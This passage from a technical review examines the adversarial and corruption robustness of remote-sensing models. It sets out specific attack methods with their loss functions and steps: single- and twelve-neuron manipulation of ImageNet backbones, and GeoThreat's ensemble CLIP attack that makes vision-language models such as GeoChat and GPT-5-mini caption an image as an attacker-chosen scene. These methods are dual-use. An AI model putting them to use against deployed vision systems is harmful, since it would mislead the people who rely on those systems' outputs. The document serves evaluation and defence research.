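Among the four encoders that share the ViT-B/32 design, the two trained on overhead images were the most and the least vulnerable, so training on overhead images had no consistent effect. The measure of vulnerability is also ambiguous, because the altered image does show clouds. A text about clouds is therefore partly correct, and an encoder that recognises clouds well will look more vulnerable. The gain from optimising the cloud is a better sign of adversarial weakness. It was 27 percentage points for GeoRSCLIP, 2 for RemoteCLIP and 3 for the OpenAI encoder of the same design.

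The clouds are visible, unlike a perturbation with a small ε. After JPEG compression, resizing or mild blurring, weather text still reached the top five for 37% to 43% of images on GeoRSCLIP. *GeoThreat* (2026) tests attacks on complete vision-language models for overhead images, including GeoChat.

### Haze, blur and noise

Researchers have tested corruptions much more thoroughly than attacks. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve corruptions at five severities to high-resolution optical images. The corruptions included cloud, haze, blur, noise, compression, missing strips of data, and geometric changes such as rotation. The six tasks were scene classification, segmentation, object detection, captioning, question answering and locating an object from a description. For each model, *REOBench* calculated the drop from the score on clean images to the average score on corrupted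 ones.

| Pretraining method | Examples | Drop in classification accuracy (points) | Drop in segmentation overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | SatMAE, Scale-MAE, RVSA | 12.2 to 29.4 | 8.6 to 10.4 |
| Contrastive, with text | RemoteCLIP, GeoRSCLIP | 5.1 to 8.3 | 5.2 to 7.8 |
| Vision-language | GeoChat, VHM | 3.9 to 5.0 | Not tested |

Li and colleagues suggest that masked training makes an encoder depend on fine local detail, which corruptions destroy, while training it to match images to captions teaches it the general content of an image. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in training data and clean accuracy, and the masked and contrastive models lost similar amounts of performance on object detection.

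A model that loses more performance on corrupted images can still outperform one that loses less. Scale-MAE's segmentation overlap fell from 68.9% on clean images to an average of 60.0% on corrupted ones, which was still higher than the best contrastive model's 56.8% on clean images. The averages cover twelve corruptions, whose effects varied widely by model. Motion blur cut RVSA's classification accuracy from 84.6% to 23.5% but SatMAE's only from 72.1% to 63.9%. Haze cut SatMAE's to 28.3%.

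Lehmann and colleagues tested a different set of models. They compared eight satellite-pretrained encoders, including Prithvi, Clay, DOFA and TerraMind, with seven general-purpose ones and a baseline of random filters. All 16 encoders stayed frozen and used the same simple head for a given type of task. The tests applied sensor noise and motion blur at five severities to four classification and five segmentation datasets, plus synthetic cloud for classification.

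On clean images, the satellite-pretrained encoders averaged 84.7% accuracy in classification and the general-purpose ones averaged 83.9%. At the middle severity, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 66% under motion blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under sensor noise. The satellite-pretrained encoders were no more stable than those pretrained on ImageNet.

The order of the models changed too. Lehmann and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Sixteen encoders make 120 pairs. If a pairs keep their order from one ranking to the other and b pairs swap, then

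τ = (a − b) / 120.

A τ of 1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation and −1 a complete reversal. The accuracy rankings on clean images and under middle-severity cloud had a τ of 0.39, so about 83 pairs of encoders kept their order and 37 swapped. For middle-severity sensor noise, τ was 0.05, with about 63 pairs keeping their order and 57 swapping. At the highest noise level it was −0.13. Part of this is luck, since most encoders were close to guessing at that level and small random differences could reorder them. Still, accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to how well an encoder handles sensor noise.

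The study's main subject was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same three visible bands, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images was about 0.02 for both satellite-pretrained and general-purpose encoders. Under middle-severity cloud, the gap grew to 0.44 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.25 for the general-purpose ones, nearly always because the models were too confident. Two common remedies, rescaling the confidence scores and averaging several heads, did not fix this. An operator therefore cannot rely on low confidence to identify a damaged image. An attacked image is probably even harder to catch this way, because the attacker can optimise for a confident wrong answer.

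Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far the corruptions moved the embeddings, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another. The score averaged 0.82 for satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.61 for general-purpose ones. The satellite-pretrained encoders' embeddings therefore moved less, but these encoders lost just as much accuracy as the general-purpose ones. Although attacks on a shared encoder work by moving the embedding, a test that measures only that movement could make satellite-pretrained encoders look safer than they are.

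An encoder pretrained on radar images may still use the background to identify a vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) compares SARATR-X, an encoder pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network pretrained on photographs. When the vehicle was erased from each image, SARATR-X named the missing vehicle correctly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than the other network, so it had learned more from the background. This was not an adversarial test, but it suggests that an attacker might reduce accuracy somewhat by changing only the background.

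### Training on perturbed images and questions

One response to corruptions is to train on them. *RemoteShield* (Min, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model. It used four versions of each of about 20,000 tasks on overhead images: the original, one with cloud and fog over the image, one with the question reworded to imitate hurried, chatty or abbreviated requests, and one with both changes.

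The model answered each version several times, and a scoring rule compared the answers with the correct one. Training then raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst, both for the original task and for the version with both changes. The table shows scores in per cent, with the loss in points in brackets.

| Task | Starting model, clean to perturbed | RemoteShield, clean to perturbed |
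|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 68.2 to 63.3 (4.9) | 75.1 to 70.7 (4.4) |
| Answering questions | 71.4 to 58.3 (13.0) | 89.5 to 86.7 (2.8) |
| Locating objects | 54.0 to 49.4 (4.6) | 68.5 to 64.4 (4.1) |

RemoteShield was much less sensitive to perturbations than its starting model only when answering questions. On the other two tasks, it scored higher throughout but lost nearly as many points as the starting model. When Min and colleagues increased the fog from light to heavy on the object-locating task, both models lost about 18 points.

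GeoChat's loss of accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation. Min and colleagues found that its accuracy on AID, a set of aerial scenes, fell from 65.4% to 39.3% in a test that included clouds and reworded questions. In *REOBench*, cloud or haze on images from the same set lowered its accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. The rewording may explain much of the gap, though the two teams also made their clouds differently.

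RemoteShield's training resembles adversarial training, except that the clouds are random and the language model's rewordings are not designed to cause errors. Min and colleagues did not report a test against an optimised attack, so RemoteShield's resistance to one is unknown.

### Average error and worst-case error

A model can score well on a corruption benchmark and still be easy to attack, because the benchmark averages error over many altered images and an attacker needs only one that works. *REOBench*, for example, has 60 corrupted versions of each image, from twelve corruptions at five severities. A model that misread exactly one version of every image would have an average accuracy of 98.3%, but an attacker who could choose the version would succeed every time. An attacker who can edit pixels has far more versions to choose from.

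Random noise is an especially poor guide to the worst case because its changes mostly cancel out. In a linear model with n weights of equal size, an attack shifts the score √n times as far as typical noise of the same strength, or 388 times as far for a three-band image of 224 by 224 pixels. To match an attack that changes every value by one brightness level, the noise would need a standard deviation of 388 levels, more than the whole 8-bit range, so no noise test that leaves the picture recognisable could reveal this weakness.

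Experiments show the same pattern in deep networks, even though they are not linear. Some networks compare two images of a place and map what changed, such as farmland turning into buildings. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports that random noise and jitter did limited harm to such networks, while gradient-based attacks substantially lowered their scores.

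Adversarial robustness does not ensure tolerance of corruptions either. Training against changes of up to 8/255 does not expose a model to thick cloud, which changes pixel values by far more, or to roofs in another country. *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* (Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer, 2021) examines whether adversarial training might help with unfamiliar places anyway. Its task-specific networks were trained to outline roofs in the AIRS dataset, then tested there and on Vaihingen, a German town. The attack was a single gradient step that changed each pixel value by 2/255. The table gives the percentage overlap between the predicted and true roofs.

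| Training | AIRS | AIRS, attacked | Vaihingen | Vaihingen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 | 63 | 58 | 44 |
| Adversarial | 72 | 68 | 62 | 54 |
| Ordinary, with extra images from other datasets | 85 | 77 | 80 | 69 |

Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues concluded that adversarial robustness seems uncorrelated with robustness to new places, but their figures support a weaker claim. With adversarial training, the attack lowered scores by 4 points instead of 11 on AIRS and by 8 instead of 14 in Vaihingen. Adversarial training also raised the Vaihingen score without an attack by 4 points, far less than the 22 points gained from extra images. The network with extra images lost almost as much to the attack as the ordinary one, but it still had the highest scores under attack because its scores without an attack were so much higher. A stronger attack such as PGD might have reversed that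 order.

Their object detection results fit the conclusion better. In one vehicle-detection network, extra images raised the detection score from 53 to 62 on clean images but only from 30 to 31 under attack. A defence that penalises sensitivity to small changes left the clean score at 53 and raised the score under attack to 36. These experiments used small networks and a weak attack, so they don't show how strongly the two kinds of robustness are related in foundation models, but they are a reason to measure the two separately.

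### The missing experiment

To test whether satellite pretraining changes adversarial robustness, a team would have to pretrain the same architecture once on everyday photographs and once on satellite images. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the pretraining method, the number of images and the three visible bands. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) reports that, on everyday images, adversarial perturbations harm masked autoencoders much more than encoders pretrained in other ways. Comparing Prithvi with CLIP would therefore mix the effect of the method with the effect of the images.

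A small laboratory could run the attacks on public models without pretraining anything. Meta has released two ViT-L versions of its DINOv3 encoder, one trained on everyday images and the other on satellite images. The comparison would be imperfect because the two training sets also differ in size.

Both encoders would then get the same heads for the same tasks, first frozen and then fine-tuned. Their clean accuracy has to match, because a model that gets an image right by only a small margin is easier to push into an error. If one encoder is less accurate, the team can train its head on more labelled examples until the gap is within about a point. They should attack only the images that both models label correctly.

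Each attack would use the same budgets, defined as changes in measured light before either model rescales its input. After testing the usual small values, the team should keep raising ε until accuracy collapses. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so if a model still seems accurate at that point, the attack is faulty. This check would have flagged HyperSIGMA's flat curve as suspect.

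If either model has a defence, the attack must account for it. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack on a defence that randomly shifts its input images. The attack averaged each gradient over ten random shifts and computed it through every part of the system. On most measures, this lowered detection scores by 5 to 10 points more than ordinary PGD did.

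For transfer attacks, the team needs a second pretraining run of each encoder from a different random start. Each encoder would serve in turn as surrogate and target, as in the tests by Arakelyan and colleagues on models that share a backbone. The attack success rates would fill this table:

| Attack built on | Tested on the same encoder | Tested on the second run | Tested on the other kind of encoder |
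|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday encoder | White-box | Everyday to everyday | Everyday to satellite |
| Satellite encoder | White-box | Satellite to satellite | Satellite to everyday |

The second runs provide a baseline. Suppose attacks built on the encoder pretrained on everyday images succeed on 30% of images against the satellite encoder. If they also succeed on 30% against the second everyday-image encoder, the type of pretraining image makes little difference to transfer. If they succeed on 70% there, satellite pretraining blocks more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have transferred.

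The number of test images limits how small a difference the team can detect. For a success rate p measured on n independent images, the 95% interval extends either way by about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 500 images and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 500), or 4.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 45.6% to 54.4%. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate sets of images, has a wider margin of 6.2 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 images per encoder. Testing both encoders on the same images reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones.

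The formula assumes that the images are independent, but neighbouring tiles from one satellite scene are not, so the test set should draw on many places and dates. The formula also ignores variation between pretraining runs. Two runs of each encoder give only a rough estimate of that variation, and if they differ by more than the everyday and satellite encoders do, the team would need more runs before drawing a conclusion.

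## Attacks built on ImageNet models and applied to overhead-image classifiers

Many classifiers of overhead images began as networks trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. A developer downloads such a network, retrains its last layer or two on satellite or aerial images, and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker can download the same network. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage an attacker can do using only that public copy.

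In this threat model, described as grey-box, the attacker has the pretrained weights but no overhead images, no list of the victim's classes and no way to query the victim's model. As with other attacks on a shared encoder, the attacker hopes that disrupting the public network's internal activations will also disrupt whatever head the victim has added.

### Raising one neuron

Bai and colleagues' attack, adversarial neuron manipulation, forces one input to the network's last layer far above its usual value. In ResNet-50, that layer has 2,048 inputs, each the output of one neuron.

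Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, had already explained why this can work against a final layer that the attacker has never seen. For each class, that layer multiplies every neuron's value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.3 for "harbour" and 0.1 for "runway". Increasing its value by 10 raises the harbour score by 2 more than the runway score, which multiplies the odds of harbour over runway by e², or about 7.4. The attacker doesn't know which class will gain, but a large enough value will favour some class whatever the image shows. Rezaei and Liu used the idea against face recognition, starting from a blank image and placing no limit on the changes.

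Bai and colleagues, who do not cite that work, add a perturbation budget. Write φ(x) for the chosen neuron's value on image x and t for a high target value. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise the average of ( t − φ(x + δ) )² over many images x, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

They say the update will "maximize" this loss, but their update rule subtracts the gradient, which minimises it. The rule is right, because maximising the loss would push the neuron away from its target.

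The attacker averages across 5,000 ImageNet photographs to produce one fixed pattern, then adds it to every overhead image. The earlier PGD examples needed a new calculation for each image, but the attacker can prepare this pattern before the satellite takes the picture.

For the attack to work well, the target activation has to be well outside the neuron's normal range. One ResNet-50 neuron had a mean activation of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.20 on ImageNet photographs. An aerial-scene classifier was 94.5% accurate without an attack and 86.5% accurate with the target set at that mean. Accuracy fell to 58.2% with the target one standard deviation above the mean, and to 5.3% with it ten above, at about 2.25. Guessing among the 21 classes would give 4.8%. Targets of 10 to 5,000 did less damage, leaving accuracy between 8.8% and 18.4%, even though those runs were longer. Bai and colleagues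 therefore set the target ten standard deviations above the mean.

That setting was chosen by looking at a victim model's accuracy, which a real grey-box attacker could not do. The advantage is probably small, since an attacker could tune the attack on a stand-in classifier trained on any public set of aerial images.

### Choosing twelve neurons

A stronger version of the attack raises twelve neurons together. It starts from one seed neuron and repeatedly adds the candidate that shares the most mutual information with those already chosen. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Bai and colleagues assume that the neurons' values follow a normal distribution, which gives

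I(Ω; φ) = ½ ln [ det Σ(Ω) × var(φ) / det Σ(Ω ∪ φ) ],

where Ω is the set chosen so far, φ is the candidate, Σ is a matrix of covariances and det is its determinant. When Ω holds a single neuron whose correlation with the candidate is ρ, this reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A candidate with a correlation of 0.6 scores 0.22 and one with 0.9 scores 0.83, so the search picks the neuron that is most strongly correlated with the seed.

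Mutual information can detect non-linear relationships that correlation misses, and Bai and colleagues present it as an improvement for that reason. But their formula contains only variances and covariances, so it cannot detect them. The method may still help, because neuron activations that usually rise together should be easier to raise with one pattern.

### Victims that share the surrogate's weights

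The victim models were two ResNets and two VGGs, both older families of convolutional networks that scan an image with small filters. Bai and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each ResNet and the last three layers of each VGG. In this report's terms, these are frozen encoders, although the paper calls them fine-tuned.

The classifiers were trained and tested on two sets of aerial scenes. UCM has 2,100 images in 21 classes, such as runways and storage tanks, at a ground sample distance of 0.3 m. AID has 10,000 images in 30 classes at 0.5 to 8 m. Half of each set was used for testing. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice that of most attacks described so far, and every figure is an average over ten perturbations. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent when the attacker built the perturbations on the same pretrained network.

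| Dataset | Victim | No attack | One neuron | Twelve random neurons | Twelve chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | ResNet-18 | 93.2 | 18.3 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| UCM | ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| UCM | VGG-11 | 90.8 | 50.2 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| UCM | VGG-19 | 91.3 | 28.4 | 18.1 | 16.8 |
| AID | ResNet-18 | 89.7 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| AID | ResNet-50 | 90.4 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| AID | VGG-11 | 89.8 | 35.9 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
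| AID | VGG-19 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

Most of the gain over the single-neuron attack comes from using more neurons. Using twelve random neurons instead of one lowered average accuracy by a further 10 percentage points on UCM and 8 on AID. Choosing the twelve by mutual information lowered it by only another 2 or 3 points.

Bai and colleagues used only these variants of the same attack as baselines. They did not try random noise at 16/255, which would have shown how much of the damage comes from the size of the change alone. They also did not try an attack that pushes the whole embedding away from its starting point, so there is no evidence that singling out neurons works better than that.

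### Victims with different weights

Bai and colleagues report in their introduction that the twelve-neuron attack lowers the accuracy of "unseen models" by 48 percentage points on UCM and 60 percentage points on AID. In these tests, the victim had a different architecture from the surrogate, and they added two compact networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3, as victims.

Both figures are too high, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Each surrogate was tested against five victims of other architectures, and the results table leaves the cell for the surrogate's own architecture blank. The published averages match those obtained by dividing by six and counting the blank as a fall to zero accuracy. With ResNet-18 as surrogate on UCM, for example, the five drops total 218.1 points, an average of 43.6. Adding ResNet-18's own clean accuracy of 93.2 and dividing by six gives the published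 51.9. The same calculation reproduces all eight averages for the twelve-neuron attack. Without the blank cells, the average drop is 39 points on UCM and 54 on AID.

Sorting the individual results by how closely surrogate and victim are related gives the following average drops, in percentage points.

| Victim compared with surrogate | UCM, one neuron | UCM, twelve neurons | AID, one neuron | AID, twelve neurons |
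|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained weights | 63.0 | 74.7 | 69.7 | 80.0 |
| Another network in the same family | 40.6 | 57.4 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| A network from another family | 21.9 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 50.4 |

(The published average for the same weights and twelve neurons on UCM is 76.0, but it includes a drop for VGG-19 that is 5 points larger than the accuracies imply.)

Damage falls steadily as the target's architecture becomes less closely related to the surrogate's, but it is still serious when the two are unrelated. An attacker who guesses the wrong public model loses about half of the attack's effect on UCM and a little over a third on AID. The damage also depends on which surrogate the attacker uses. On UCM, MobileNetV3 loses 21 points to patterns built on VGG-11 and 35 to patterns built on ResNet-18.

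### Frozen and fully fine-tuned victims

Bai and colleagues did not test a victim model with all its weights retrained. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) had tested one in *Renofeation*, using Rezaei and Liu's type of attack on everyday photographs. They built perturbations on a public ResNet-18 and used them to attack three kinds of ResNet-18 classifier. The table shows the attack success rate as a percentage of the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.

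| Images | Only last layer retrained | All weights fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 96.1 | 89.4 | 6.0 |
| Birds | 96.5 | 50.3 | 6.1 |
| Human actions | 92.5 | 73.8 | 5.8 |
| Indoor scenes | 89.0 | 54.8 | 6.7 |
| Flowers | 86.4 | 14.1 | 3.0 |

The protection from full fine-tuning ranged from strong to almost nonexistent. Chin and colleagues found that the attack was less effective on victim models whose weights had moved further from the public ones. Their perturbation budget was 0.4, or 102 brightness levels out of 255, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well an invisible change would work. Comparing the columns is more informative because every victim faced the same attack.

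A better attack removes much of the protection that fine-tuning offers. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked vision transformers, the architecture behind Prithvi and Clay, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. Their method first measures how far it can turn the outputs of the network's first layer away from their original directions. If the change is too small, it searches the middle and deep layers for the four that are easiest to disturb and attacks those together. The models were wrong on 93% of attacked images after full fine-tuning and 95% after LoRA, averaged over ten sets of everyday images and three pretraining methods. These rates include images that the models got wrong before the attack.

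Which layers were easiest to disturb depended on the pretraining method. In a masked autoencoder, they were the shallow layers, and attacks on fully fine-tuned versions of that model succeeded 95% of the time. Pulfer and colleagues' masked autoencoder kept 87% accuracy under attack after full fine-tuning, but the dataset was far larger and the attack budget smaller, so Zheng and colleagues' result is probably the closer guide for users with few labels.

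Fine-tuning the whole network is still somewhat safer than retraining only its final layers. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) reports the same result and also finds that networks pretrained on ImageNet were more sensitive to attacks than networks trained only on the final task.

### When the attacker has overhead images

Earlier researchers usually gave the attacker a surrogate model that already classified overhead scenes. In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022), the attacker builds perturbations on such a surrogate, for example a ResNet-18, and applies them to other classifiers. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) turned this set-up into a benchmark. They trained 23 classifiers (19 convolutional networks and 4 transformers) on AID and used each one as both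 surrogate and victim for five kinds of attack.

The strongest attack tested lowered every classifier's accuracy to below 0.05% when the attacker had full knowledge of the target model. Perturbations built on ResNet-50 also worked well against the four other ResNets, but perturbations transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers. Single-step attacks limited to small perturbations hardly transferred.

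Network size made no difference to white-box attacks. Under black-box attack, larger members of a family resisted better, although the most robust was usually the second largest. Mei and colleagues suggest that the largest networks had overfitted to accidental details of the training images, but they did not test this. With only two to five sizes in each family, the second-largest network's lead could also be chance. Zheng and colleagues later saw a similar trend in transformers attacked through their own public copies. The success rate fell from 93% for a small model to 88% for a medium one and 75% for a large one. Size therefore seems to give some protection against transfer, but most attacks on the large model still succeeded.

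Attacks can transfer well even between model families when the surrogate is trained on the same kind of image as the victim. In *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained six networks to recognise ships in overhead images and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A standard attack, PGD with momentum, built on VGG-16 succeeded on 99% of images against VGG-19, 79% to 87% against two ResNets and a DenseNet, and 50% against an Inception-ResNet. In Bai and colleagues' tests between families, victims lost about 38% of their original accuracy on UCM and 57% on AID. The datasets and attacks differ too much for a strict comparison, but access to the victim's kind of image appears to help the attacker.

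Transfer also depends on the task and the form of the perturbation. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, plain PGD attacks succeeded only 4% of the time on average when transferred to a different change-detection model. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, achieved 84% transfer between scene classifiers by optimising the shape of artificial fog. The fog is visible and has no pixel budget, so this rate cannot be compared directly with the others. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the fog's broad, smooth structure, which different networks process similarly.

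### What the victims inherited from ImageNet

A surrogate model and its victim can share both their weights and the images they were trained on. In Bai and colleagues' same-network tests, they share both. In the tests between ResNets and VGGs, they share only the training images, because each network learned its own weights from ImageNet, and the attack still did considerable damage. The description of these victims as having no "architectural or training similarities" with the surrogates is therefore wrong for the ResNets and VGGs.

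A satellite-pretrained encoder that started from random weights shares neither weights nor training images with an ImageNet model. The nearest comparison is in Chin and colleagues' results, where networks trained from scratch on a different set of photographs resisted the ImageNet attack on 93% to 97% of the images they had first classified correctly. This suggests that Prithvi might be much less exposed to ImageNet-based attacks than the models Bai and colleagues attacked. But Chin and colleagues used a single-neuron attack, which was the weaker one in Bai and colleagues' tests, and they attacked small classifiers of everyday objects.

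Clay and DOFA fall in between because they were trained with the help of general-purpose encoders but did not take all their weights from them. Chin and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights to imitate a public model's internal outputs were much harder to fool than networks that started from the public weights. Imitating a model may therefore pass on less of its weakness than copying its weights does.

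Bai and colleagues' results apply most directly to the many working classifiers that contain a frozen ImageNet network. The researchers did not measure the risk to encoders trained from scratch on satellite data. An inexpensive test would apply the same twelve-neuron patterns to two ResNet-50 classifiers of three-band aerial scenes, one with a frozen ImageNet encoder and the other with a frozen encoder trained from scratch on satellite images. It would use random noise of the same strength as a control, which the original experiment lacked.

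## Attacks built on CLIP and applied to vision-language models

In a vision-language model such as GeoChat, a vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, a small connector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Many developers take the encoder from CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP's weights are public, so attackers commonly use it as a surrogate.

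*GeoThreat* (July 2026) presents a targeted attack on models that describe overhead images. The attacker tries to make the model describe an image as if it were a different one that the attacker has chosen. In one published example, models described a residential area as parking lots and cars. Neuron manipulation, the attack on ImageNet-based classifiers, is meant only to cause some wrong answer.

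### Matching the whole image and its parts

CLIP's encoder outputs one embedding for each patch of an image, called a patch token, and one for the whole image, called the class token. GeoThreat alters the source image x so that its patch and class tokens move towards those of the target image t.

For the class token c, the attack minimises

1 − cos( c(x + δ), c(t) ).

This moves the overall meaning, for example from "housing" towards "car park". It may leave local details behind, such as the shapes of roofs, so GeoThreat also works on the patches. It scores each patch by how much attention the encoder pays to it and how strongly that attention affects the similarity to the target, then keeps the top half. For each selected patch token pᵢ, it builds a reference rᵢ, which is a weighted average of the target's patch tokens with more weight on those that resemble pᵢ. The second loss is

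1 − average of cos( pᵢ, rᵢ ) over the selected patches.

The attack adds half of this loss to the first one and lowers the total with a version of PGD.

GeoThreat averages the total over five CLIP encoders of different sizes: ViT-B/32, B/16, L/14, H/14 and g/14. The letter gives the size of the network and the number gives the patch width in pixels. Averaging discourages changes that help the attack on only one encoder. Suppose brightening a pixel helps the attack by 3 units on one encoder but hurts it by 1 unit on each of the other four. An attack on the first encoder alone would brighten the pixel, but an attack on the average would darken it. GeoThreat also shuffles blocks of the image at random before each step, which makes the perturbation depend less on the exact layout.

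### Success rates on captions

The captioning test used 500 pairs of images. Each pair had one image from UCM and one from SIRI-WHU, another set of overhead scenes. The two images showed different types of land cover, and each served in turn as source and target. The classification test used ten pairs of classes from AID, with 50 images per class, and each model had to pick a class from a list. The attack ran for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

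The seven victim models were three general-purpose models with public weights (InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL), two commercial models (GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash), and two models that specialise in overhead images (GeoChat and TEOChat). The captioning results leave out Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The table shows the percentage of attacks on captions that succeeded. In each cell, the first figure is for UCM images perturbed towards SIRI-WHU targets, and the second is for the reverse. AttackVLM is a 2023 method that matches embeddings. SSA-CWA is usually the strongest of the eight older attacks in the comparison.

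| Victim | AttackVLM, L/14 only | AttackVLM, H/14 only | AttackVLM, five encoders | SSA-CWA, five encoders | GeoThreat, five encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 8.0 / 21.8 | 22.0 / 36.6 | 42.0 / 64.8 | 64.4 / 72.6 | 88.0 / 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6 / 12.2 | 6.2 / 10.6 | 18.6 / 36.4 | 47.2 / 54.8 | 73.2 / 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 10.6 / 19.0 | 25.2 / 33.6 | 36.0 / 51.6 | 64.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 83.0 |
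| GPT-5-mini | 2.4 / 5.8 | 4.6 / 6.4 | 8.8 / 18.2 | 29.6 / 39.4 | 50.0 / 70.6 |
| GeoChat | 11.0 / 20.8 | 16.0 / 15.4 | 30.2 / 39.8 | 45.2 / 55.2 | 72.0 / 75.0 |
| TEOChat | 8.6 / 13.8 | 23.0 / 36.2 | 38.2 / 54.6 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 72.6 |

A language model scored the similarity between the victim model's captions for the attacked image and the real target image. An attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.5. Without an attack, no caption passed and the average score was between 0.08 and 0.17, so stock phrases such as "an aerial view" did not produce false successes.

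The success rate still depends on the threshold. For GPT-5-mini with SIRI-WHU targets, the average score was 0.50 and half of the attacks passed. If many scores were close to 0.5, a slightly stricter threshold would have cut that rate sharply, but the paper reports results for only one threshold. GeoChat's average scores were higher, at 0.63 and 0.64, but a passing caption could still name the right kind of place and get the details wrong.

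The images were also only 224 pixels a side, which covers 67 m of ground at 0.3 m resolution. A square scene 11 km wide would need about 27,000 such tiles, each with its own perturbation. The experiment replaced the meaning of the whole image. An adversary would probably find it more useful to hide one aircraft while keeping the rest of the description correct, which is a different task.

### Where the improvement comes from

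Attacks work much better with several encoders. AttackVLM reached 16.0% and 20.8% on GeoChat with its best single encoder, and 30.2% and 39.8% with all five. GeoThreat roughly doubled the five-encoder figures with the same encoders and budget.

Patch matching explains only part of that improvement. In a test with SIRI-WHU targets, a version of GeoThreat that matched only the class token succeeded on 66.6% of images against TEOChat, compared with 38.2% for AttackVLM and 70.8% for the full method. On LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 61.8%, 18.6% and 73.2%. The rest of the improvement probably comes largely from the random shuffling, which the researchers also credit for SSA-CWA's strength, but they did not test GeoThreat without shuffling.

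The choice of patches made a modest difference. On LLaVA-1.5, GeoThreat succeeded 66.6% of the time with randomly chosen patches, 67.2% with patches chosen by attention alone and 73.2% with its own scoring method. On TEOChat, the scoring method beat random choice by 3.6 percentage points, but with 500 images that difference could be due to chance.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason why attention helps so little. On everyday photographs, it compares the 20% of patches that mattered most to CLIP's L/14 encoder with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, was 0.112. Two random selections would have an overlap of 0.111, because they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%. CLIP's attention was therefore no better than chance at locating the parts of the image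 that LLaVA used.

### Whether remote-sensing models are more vulnerable

The researchers conclude that GeoChat and TEOChat show "more pronounced vulnerability" than the other models. They base this on the classification test, whose results appear only as a bar chart. In the captioning test, however, attacks succeeded less often on the two remote-sensing models (72.6% on average) than on the three general-purpose models with public weights (81.9%).

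Differences in ordinary accuracy could explain the classification result. Even an attack that copied the target's embedding perfectly would only make the victim answer as it does for the real target image, and that answer might be wrong. *TEOChat* (Irvin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy on AID of 80.9% for TEOChat, 72.0% for GeoChat and 52.4% for Video-LLaVA, the general-purpose model from which TEOChat was developed. If the ten class pairs are typical, a perfect attack would succeed about 81% of the time on TEOChat and 52% on Video-LLaVA. The better classifier would look more vulnerable because it recognises the target class more often. The captioning test avoids this problem by comparing each victim with itself.

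LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat are the fairest pair to compare because GeoChat is LLaVA-1.5 with further training on overhead images. GeoThreat succeeded less often on GeoChat than on LLaVA-1.5 in both directions, by 1.2 and 5.8 points. With 500 images, the smaller gap could easily be due to chance, and the larger one is close to the limit of what chance could explain. The weaker AttackVLM, using all five encoders, succeeded more often on GeoChat, so specialising in overhead images had no consistent effect on vulnerability.

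### The encoders inside GeoChat and TEOChat

This is less surprising given how the two models were built. *GeoChat* describes a model that uses CLIP's 336-pixel L/14 encoder, with its positional encoding interpolated to accept 504-pixel images. Training updated only the language model, using LoRA, and left the encoder and connector frozen.

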